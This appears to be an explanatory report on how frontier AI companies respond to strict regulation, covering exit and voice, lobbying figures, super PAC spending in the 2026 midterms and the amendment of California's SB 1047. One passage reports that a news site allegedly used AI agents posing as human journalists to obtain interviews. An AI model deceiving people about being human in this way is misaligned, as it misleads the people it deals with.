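# Lobbying, relocation threats and reduced safety cooperation by AI companies facing strict regulation

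## What can an AI company do when a government tightens control?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are usually called frontier developers. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have been deciding how far to control what these companies build. A company that dislikes a rule can obey it, lobby against it, challenge it in court, stop selling a product where it applies, move some of its work to another country, or give less help to the government bodies that test AI models for dangers. The companies know that legislators usually have to guess their response before voting.

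In the United States, much of this was still undecided in December 2026. Six chief executives had signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September, but Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, want binding law. It is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

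### Stringent controls and transparency duties

Stringent controls are binding rules that can stop or delay the training, release or export of an AI model. Transparency duties require a company to publish or report information but do not otherwise restrict what it does.

Licensing is the most sweeping kind of strict control. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released a framework under which any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a license from Congress. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority, and all companies would need new approval every ten years. Developers of high-risk systems would also need approval before release, which would require them to demonstrate the systems' safety in isolated government testing facilities. The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill and does not define "AI company",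 as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out.

Export controls require a government licence to send goods, software or technical data abroad or to provide them to foreign nationals. The current American dispute is about AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that members of both parties pushed that month to put stricter controls into the year-end defense bill. A limit on computing power can cap the computation used to train a model or restrict the data centers that house the machines. US voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in 2026, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending AI proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

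Anthropic drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Its transparency rules would require developers to publish safety plans, release public reports on new models and tell the Department of Commerce about major safety incidents. The bill also includes a stringent but narrow control that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

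The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, also combines incident reports and independent audits with a power to stop a model. But according to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development, release or even internal use by "emergency order", on the Secretary's own finding of imminent catastrophic risk. For a company with a finished model waiting, whether an official can stop the release alone or must first persuade a judge may matter more than anything else in either text. Lobbying will probably concentrate on clauses like that.

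*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, known as preemption. Preemption would spare companies from complying with differing state rules, so a developer might reasonably accept some strict federal rules in exchange.

### Voice and exit

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Someone who sees an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman (1978) applied the idea to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. He noted that Montesquieu and Adam Smith had welcomed movable wealth as a check on arbitrary rulers, but he thought that in his own day capital flight tended to make needed reforms harder.

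Companies can try to influence the government (voice) or leave its jurisdiction (exit). *The Political Economy of Corporate Exit* (Kuo and Means, 2018) says that scholars of corporate politics have studied little besides voice, which includes contributions, lobbying, trade groups and political advertising. It argues that exit should be considered alongside these because it strengthens a company's voice. A company that can leave may never need to, since it can tell the government what would make it go.

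Lobbying and lawsuits are forms of voice. So is drafting a bill, as Anthropic did, because a company can use voice to ask for a rule as well as to oppose one. Exit takes two forms, which people often confuse. Market withdrawal means no longer offering a product in a jurisdiction, which a company can do without moving. Relocation means moving the company's legal seat, staff, computing hardware or model development elsewhere, perhaps while still selling to customers in the jurisdiction it left.

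Reduced safety cooperation falls somewhere between voice (lobbying) and exit (relocation). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models under agreements with the developers. A company that cooperates voluntarily can legally give them later access, fewer test results or less staff time. It stays in the country and withdraws only from the testing relationship. A law that made the tests compulsory would remove most of this leverage.

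A company can also comply, an option that gets too little attention in arguments about threats. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model a three-step game in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade or withdraw, and the government then decides whether to extend its reach. They consider evasion relatively rare, even among firms that deliver digital goods. Companies sometimes do more than the law requires. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple put the connector on its new iPhones worldwide, though it could have kept its old one elsewhere. When making one product for all markets is much cheaper than making several, the strictest large market can set the standard for everyone, which is known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that this will happen with AI, because too many governments consider the technology too vital to let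 a foreign power set its rules.

### Moving the head office may escape nothing

An AI company can have its legal seat in Delaware, its researchers in California, its chips in Texas and half its customers in Europe, and it can move any one of these without the others. Whether a move frees it from a law depends on which of these the law applies to.

Google Books shows how a well-chosen partial move can work. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use. According to Lancieri and colleagues, it avoided European copyright liability because the copying had not taken place in Europe. Google did not have to move its head office or stop serving European readers.

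Many laws leave no such gap because they apply wherever a product is sold or has its effects. The EU's AI Act can apply to a provider based anywhere if its system affects the EU market. A developer that moved its headquarters from Paris to London but kept selling in France would have the same duties as before, and would have paid for the move. Copyright may be one exception. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues see this as an incentive to train models elsewhere, regardless of where developers have their offices and customers.

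Governments can also broaden a law after a company finds a gap in it. A US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to provide emails stored in European data centers to the FBI. In 2018, Congress responded by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored. Companies can anticipate this kind of response, which Lancieri and colleagues think is partly why they so rarely try to evade the law.

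How hard it is to leave also varies. Kuo and Means say that large fixed investments and dependence on a local resource tie a company down. A back office that needs only graduates and an internet connection can move almost anywhere. Staying out of a place is also easier than leaving it, so a company has the most leverage before it builds there. Tesla got seven US states to bid against each other for a battery factory, and Nevada won with a package worth $1.4 billion.

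### When a threat to leave is credible

A threat is credible if the company would be better off carrying it out than dropping it once the rule is in force. A threat to withdraw from a market is credible when compliance would cost more than the move and the lost profit combined.

Suppose a company expects to earn $3 billion in some country over five years. Complying with a new rule would cost it $1 billion over that time, including sales lost to delayed releases. Closing its operations there, whether to withdraw or to relocate, would cost $0.5 billion. These figures and everything in the table are invented.

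| What the company does | Five-year result (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Stays and complies | 3.0 − 1.0 = $2.0 billion |
| Withdraws from the market | 0 − 0.5 = −$0.5 billion |
| Relocates, and the rule applies where developers build the model | 3.0 − 0.5 = $2.5 billion |
| Relocates, and the rule applies where customers buy the product | 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = $1.5 billion |

Withdrawing would leave the company $2.5 billion worse off than complying, so a threat to withdraw isn't credible. It would become credible only if compliance cost more than $3.5 billion. If the rule applies only where the model is built, the company gains $500 million by relocating, and officials should take a threat to relocate seriously. If the rule applies where the product is sold, a company that relocates pays for both the move and compliance. Raising the cost of compliance wouldn't make this threat more credible,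 because the company would owe that cost in either location.

The table's arithmetic leaves out some reasons a company might leave or stay. A company that deals with fifty governments might accept a loss in one country so that the others believe its next threat. It might also fear that other countries will copy the rule, which would make giving in more expensive than the local figure shows. Both reasons make leaving more likely than the table suggests, while employees who refuse to move make it less likely. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta did leave China over regulatory requirements they did not want to meet.

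### Why a bluff can still work

The government mostly doesn't know the company's costs, so a threat to leave can work even if the company would never withdraw, as is true of the company in the table. Suppose officials believe its departure would cost the country $20 billion in jobs, taxes and investment, and they value the disputed clause at $0.8 billion (these numbers are also invented). If they see a 5% chance that the company means its threat, the expected loss from keeping the clause is $1 billion, so dropping it looks prudent. The same holds for any chance above 4%.

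Governments may also overestimate what they would lose if a company left. Kuo and Means suggest that elected officials worry more about losing a business they have than about missing one they might attract, and owners of American football teams have long profited from that worry. The Indianapolis Colts raised the possibility of a move to Los Angeles and obtained $620 million in state funding for a new stadium. Between 1994 and early 2015, more than half of the league's 32 teams used a possible move to Los Angeles as leverage. Studies suggest that stadium deals rarely bring cities the economic benefits they hope for. When a team left St. Louis for Los Angeles, one commentator thought St. Louis was lucky to have lost it.

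A bluff works only on a government that depends on the company for something. Even that government has a reason to refuse, because if it gives way once, it can expect the same threat again.

### What counts as evidence

A statement, such as OpenAI's in 2023 that it might leave the European Union, is the weakest evidence that a company will leave, because it is easy to make and withdraw. A plan is stronger evidence, at least when the company has spent money on it or committed itself, for example by signing a lease, setting a budget or giving staff transfer dates. An act is the strongest evidence, such as a closed office, a product taken off sale or a test that a government body requested but did not get.

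The same scale, from statements to actions, applies to good behaviour. A chief executive who signs a voluntary accord is making a statement, whereas a company that holds back a release because an outside evaluator found a problem is taking action.

Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues treat these decisions as threats that accompany lobbying. But a company may also delay a product because it is not ready or because the market is small, and find it convenient to blame regulation. Even when a company does withhold a product, the evidence for why is still mostly the company's own statement.

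Showing that a threat changed a law is harder still. In 2016 companies signalled that they would take business out of Georgia if a religious-freedom bill became law, and the governor vetoed it. Kuo and Means, who say the bill would have legalized discrimination against same-sex couples, call corporations instrumental in defeating such measures. They may well be right, but the order of events would look the same if the governor had disliked the bill all along, or had listened to voters and used the companies as an excuse. Companies also tend to make threats over bills that are already in trouble, because pressure is most likely to work there. Lancieri and colleagues write that tech companies successfully pressured California's governor into vetoing a 2024 AI safety bill. The pressure and the veto are facts, but the claim that one led to the other needs separate evidence.

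Such evidence might be a memo, testimony from someone present at the negotiations, or an amendment that copies a company's wording. It also helps if similar bills survived when no company made threats against them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a threat had no effect because the law passed. The law may have lost its strictest clause months earlier, in a draft that few people outside the negotiations read.

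## How do AI companies spend money to influence the rules?

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of how AI companies influence American policy. The interviews were about regulatory capture, which means the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Fifteen experts raised agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen raised advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of the information that officials receive. Seven said that a company's prestige can make officials defer to it, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

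These counts show how readily the experts thought of a channel, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Election spending isn't listed separately among the six channels, but two years later it was the largest publicly visible sum. Two rival networks of AI donors spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together reported less than $6 million of federal lobbying in their most expensive quarter.

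### Federal lobbying, company by company

An organisation must file a disclosure every quarter if it discusses specific laws or regulations with federal decision-makers or their staff, as *AI Lobby Expands* explains. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Company | Third quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.3 (second quarter) |
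| Amazon | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 (first quarter) |
| Apple | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 (second quarter) |
| Nvidia | 0.64 (all of 2024) | 1.9 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 (all of 2023) | 0.92 | 1.53 |

Most of the 2023 column comes from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), with OpenAI's total from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Most of the 2025 column comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), with OpenAI's figure from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), with Apple's from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) and Meta's from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI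 labs talk antitrust* (2026). The earlier 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) for Amazon and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) for Microsoft and Google. Google's last figure covers all of Alphabet, its parent company, so part of the increase may come from a wider count.

Established technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but most of their totals have changed slowly. Meta's third-quarter spending is only 16% higher than it was three years ago. The AI specialists OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in 2022, according to Issue One. OpenAI now spends about six times as much in a quarter as it did in all of 2023.

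Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024, according to Tech Edition (2025), and to $3.1 million in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $5.6 million, compared with OpenAI's $3.75 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all spent less in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios, before reaching new highs in 2026.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the three companies' combined spending for the latest quarter at about $7.5 million, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two used the definition in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain why POGO's total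 is higher than the sum of the filings. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, since those firms report them separately and a company's own filing should already include them.

These sums don't measure opposition to regulation, because the filings don't divide the money by topic. Early in 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the permitted uses of its models, and Axios found defense procurement and "acceptable use policy" among the subjects the company raised with lawmakers. Lobbying on that dispute would appear in the same total as lobbying on export controls. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that can't be right if Anthropic, which drafted a bill to regulate its own industry, outspends OpenAI.

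By the third quarter, the companies were discussing rules much closer to the stringent controls described above. Infobae lists export controls and data center electricity costs among Anthropic's topics. OpenAI's included cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about winning supportive industrial policy as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

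### What the filings leave out

The table's biggest omission is state lobbying. California, Colorado and New York have passed some of the most disputed AI laws in the country, but a company that lobbies only a state legislature does not have to file federal lobbying reports. Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the industry, accuses Google of spending millions to shape California's AI rules, and that spending would not necessarily appear in the table. Nvidia's figure may be a partial exception, because the tax code's definition of lobbying includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public.

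Trade associations report their lobbying under their own names, so a reader cannot tell which member paid for what. In the second quarter of 2026, the technology group TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice spent $60,000, according to Issue One. Axios reports that the Data Center Coalition, which represents data center developers, spent $420,000 in the first quarter, up from $123,000 a year earlier. These sums are small compared with Meta's. Members probably value an association less for its spending than for letting them oppose a popular bill without doing so under their own names.

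The total for everyone who lobbies on AI is much larger. Washington's lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. But that figure covers many kinds of clients. *AI Lobby Expands* counts insurers, health care companies and universities among the more than 550 organisations that lobbied on AI in the first half of 2024. A university's lobbying for research money, for example, has little to do with whether the government can stop a model's release.

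Grants to academics and think tanks don't count as lobbying either, unless the recipients go on to lobby. Ten of Wei and colleagues' experts worried about this channel, which doesn't appear on any quarterly form. Access to policymakers can also be free. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, treats the appointments as a payoff for the industry's spending, though a president who likes the technology might have chosen the same people without it.

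Meta also sought influence in ways that the filings don't show. Its executive Dina Powell McCormick spent a year courting officials, and the company gave money to non-profits linked to each party, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. Close ties to one party can become a liability when the other wins. After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, some people inside Meta asked whether she had leaned too far towards Trump.

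### How a super PAC works

A super PAC is a political committee that may accept donations of any size from companies, unions and individuals and spend unlimited sums on elections. It buys its own television time, text messages and mail for or against candidates, but may not give them money or coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

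A super PAC can work alongside a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, which leaves a gap in disclosure. Leading the Future, which AI investors and executives launched in August 2025, has this structure. Its main super PAC funds two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that committees tied to the network had hidden payments behind shell companies.

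The ads don't have to mention AI. The Washington Post reported in May that a technology-industry super PAC was running ads about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Voters can therefore help punish a politician for an AI bill they have never heard of.

### Who paid, and for whom

The Leading the Future network wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also contributed. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but HR NEWS notes that its main committee reported only $50.3 million. The rest may have been pledges or money held in other parts of the network.

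Brockman gave as an individual, so this isn't strictly OpenAI's money, but the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised him on his political giving. Lehane also held talks with his counterpart at Andreessen Horowitz before the launch.

Meta set up its own political committees to spend on state elections. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, promised "tens of millions" for AI-friendly candidates in state races around the country. A second committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, covers Meta's home state. State races are a sensible place to spend for a company worried about fifty different sets of rules, since they are cheaper than congressional races and receive less attention.

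Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network, which, too, combines super PACs with a non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and later said the money could not go to election advertisements. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) put the group's total at $80 million and attributed half of it to Anthropic, which would mean the company had given a further $20 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

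By the end of the campaign, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Between these two networks, the side that wanted more regulation spent more. The donors' other gifts shift the balance toward the side that wanted less. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). It is hard to say how much of that had to do with AI rules and how much with taxes, cryptocurrency or being on good terms with the president.

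### The Bores primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which at that point would have required developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models". Lau and colleagues report that Leading the Future called the act an example of the patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China.

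Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs".

Bores lost even though nearly twice as much outside AI money was spent for him as against him, so his defeat doesn't prove that the money worked. Attacks may work better than praise, or voters may have preferred someone else for reasons unrelated to either network, and one result can't show which explanation is right.

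The effect on other politicians could matter more than the seat. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Such a group raises a very large fund, uses some of it to punish a few opponents, and spends the rest on potential allies in both parties. Spending $8 million against Bores would be cheap if his defeat persuaded a hundred other legislators not to regulate AI.

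The threat also created problems for those who made it. OpenAI's employees protested after the race, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again. NDTV Profit also reports that the defeat mobilised advocates of AI safety. Such a threat depends on people believing that the money will be there next time, so losing a major donation weakens it.

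### What the midterms showed about the return

Leading the Future, the industry's network, backed 48 candidates, and 41 (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten (59%) won. The comparison means very little because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it.

Its record looks worse in the harder races. The Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, after American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 supporting them, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

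Public First's winning candidates were more awkward for the industry. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote leading AI laws in California and Colorado, are both going to Congress. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly survived her primary with more than $1.6 million of support from the network. But several of the Republicans it backed lost, including Scott Singer in Florida. As in Bores' race, the network that spent more in Singer's race lost. Public First backed him with $857,000, while Leading the Future backed the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, with about $300,000.

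Politicians who receive AI industry money may still support regulating AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". It also supported Jay Obernolte, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), shortly before he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to suspend a model. The network may have cared more about overriding the states than about what the federal government would do afterwards, or it may have misjudged some of the candidates it funded.

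Both networks largely stopped spending after the primaries. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, as summarised by HR NEWS. One explanation is that advertising can do more in primaries, because few people vote in them and many of those who do know little about the candidates. Leading the Future gave roughly this reason. The Intercept's explanation is that the industry retreated once it saw how unpopular AI and data centers had become. Both explanations can be true. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

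That poll is the best argument that the money will buy less influence than its donors hoped. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. That is also the outcome he favors. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a company that only wants to prevent a law doesn't need a majority. It needs enough allies to hold up a vote or demand a weaker clause, and 41 winners are a reasonable start, even if their support is lukewarm. On this evidence, the election money failed to produce a Congress hostile to regulation, but it may still have bought the donors a hearing.

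### Subpoenas, lawsuits and hidden publicity

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, NBC News reported. The subpoenas were part of its litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to block its conversion into a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI transparency bill SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill.

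Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode said he wasn't funding it. The question about funding seems fair in a lawsuit with Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, a California bill that still became law. A group with a handful of staff may hesitate to start another campaign if the last one left it with legal fees.

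A company can also challenge a law in court. xAI, Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over the state's AI law. Meta and Google separately challenged California's SB 976, which restricts social media feeds for minors, according to Lau and colleagues. A lawsuit can delay a rule even if the company loses, and lobbying reports don't include its cost. It is also the most open of these channels, because the company has to make its argument in public and a judge has to answer it.

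Some of the money pays for publicity that hides its source. Wired reported in May 2026 that the non-profit Build American AI was paying TikTok influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat, in a campaign that hid its donors. In June the Midas Project, a watchdog that has received a subpoena from OpenAI, traced a set of fake social media accounts to the group. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence against the technology. In its reply, Build American AI did not deny the link but said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

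A third case is less certain. The publication Model Republic linked Leading the Future to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site that allegedly used AI agents posing as human journalists to get interviews. The evidence includes a close match between the site's articles and the network's policy goals, but a sympathetic publisher could produce that match without being paid. In 2024, only seven of Wei and colleagues' 17 experts raised influence over the media, though more probably would if asked again.

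### Beside other industries

Election spending on AI is large for a single issue, but it isn't a record. Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 cycle, about $50 million more than the two AI networks together. Musk spent more than $445 million.

The sums are also tiny compared with what is at stake for the companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that federal export controls have cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, and puts the company's 2025 lobbying at $4.9 million. If half of those sales would have been profit, a year's lobbying would pay for itself by raising the chance of getting the controls lifted by just 0.02 percentage points. A company can rationally keep funding lobbying that almost never works, so its spending is weak evidence that the lobbying succeeds.

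TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had even more reason to spend, since Congress was considering a bill to force the sale of the app or ban it. ByteDance raised its federal lobbying spending from $2.8 million in 2022 to $8.7 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024, Axios reports, well above what Anthropic or OpenAI has spent in any year. Congress passed the bill in April 2024, and a majority American-owned joint venture now exists to keep TikTok available in the United States.

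## Has lobbying weakened AI laws in the United States?

Lobbying has probably weakened American AI laws, but it has not stopped states from passing them. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill that would have banned the release of an advanced model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Neither ban took effect, and both states ended up with laws that mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Much of the industry wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass one.

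It is easy to show that companies wanted the bans removed, but judging whether they caused the removal requires comparing what they requested with what changed and checking who else wanted the same changes.

### What SB 1047 first required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar ability. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". A capability was hazardous if it would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

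A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to be able to shut the model down, follow a written safety plan, and implement guidance from a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. It also could not start training the model or release it while an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. If the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, a court could order the developer to delete it. These rules could stop both training and release, but they were not a licensing system because developers first assessed their own models.

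### The objections

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen Horowitz warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses. In a later letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that the bill would weaken America's global lead in technology.

Opponents had good grounds for two of these complaints under the first version of the bill. One concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer had to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from turning its model into a new one that caused a disaster. Meta, which released its main models openly at the time, could not supervise copies on other people's machines, and it argued that the bill would discourage open release.

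Critics also complained that the bill would hurt small developers. The first version set no minimum cost, and its clause on models of similar ability would have covered cheaper models as training became more efficient. By July 2024 Wiener had limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded almost every startup. Startups that built on Meta's free models could still be harmed if Meta stopped releasing them.

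Anthropic bargained over the details of the bill. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) promised its support if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted companies to publish safety plans, but it didn't want the state to prescribe their contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, didn't implement its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable.

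Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so a regulator might enforce the wrong ones. It pointed out that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, which still proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. This is a fair argument against detailed rules, but it also favours a company that already has a safety policy and wants to keep writing its own.

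### What Wiener changed

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on August 15. Nathan Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked at the time for a group that backed the bill, and OpenAI later subpoenaed him. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as the California Legislature passed it two weeks after Wiener's announcement.

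| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing state agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly adopted: fines for developers generally required harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count in court | Adopted |
| Remove the references to perjury | Adopted |
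| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Exempt developers who make only small changes to an existing model | Adopted, with a threshold of $10 million |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Remove a vague final category of "critical harm" | Rejected |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Mostly rejected |

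In August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between its own version and the original. It now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain.

This is the best evidence that a company influenced any of the three laws, because Anthropic made specific requests in writing and legislators adopted many of them within weeks. But others had asked for some of the same changes. Wiener said the amendments addressed the concerns of industry leaders and open-source developers, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Some of the largest concessions also came before Anthropic wrote. The February text required developers to implement the state's guidance, but by July they only had to "consider" it.

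Some amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed, and subjected auditors to binding rules and fines for misrepresentation. The text that reached Newsom no longer banned risky training outright, but it still required developers to have a safety plan and a means of shutdown before training began. It kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it would have required annual independent audits from 2026.

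These concessions did not win over the bill's opponents. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but it passed the weaker final version 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By then the companies had been campaigning for months, and prominent politicians had joined them.

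### OpenAI's warning that talent would leave

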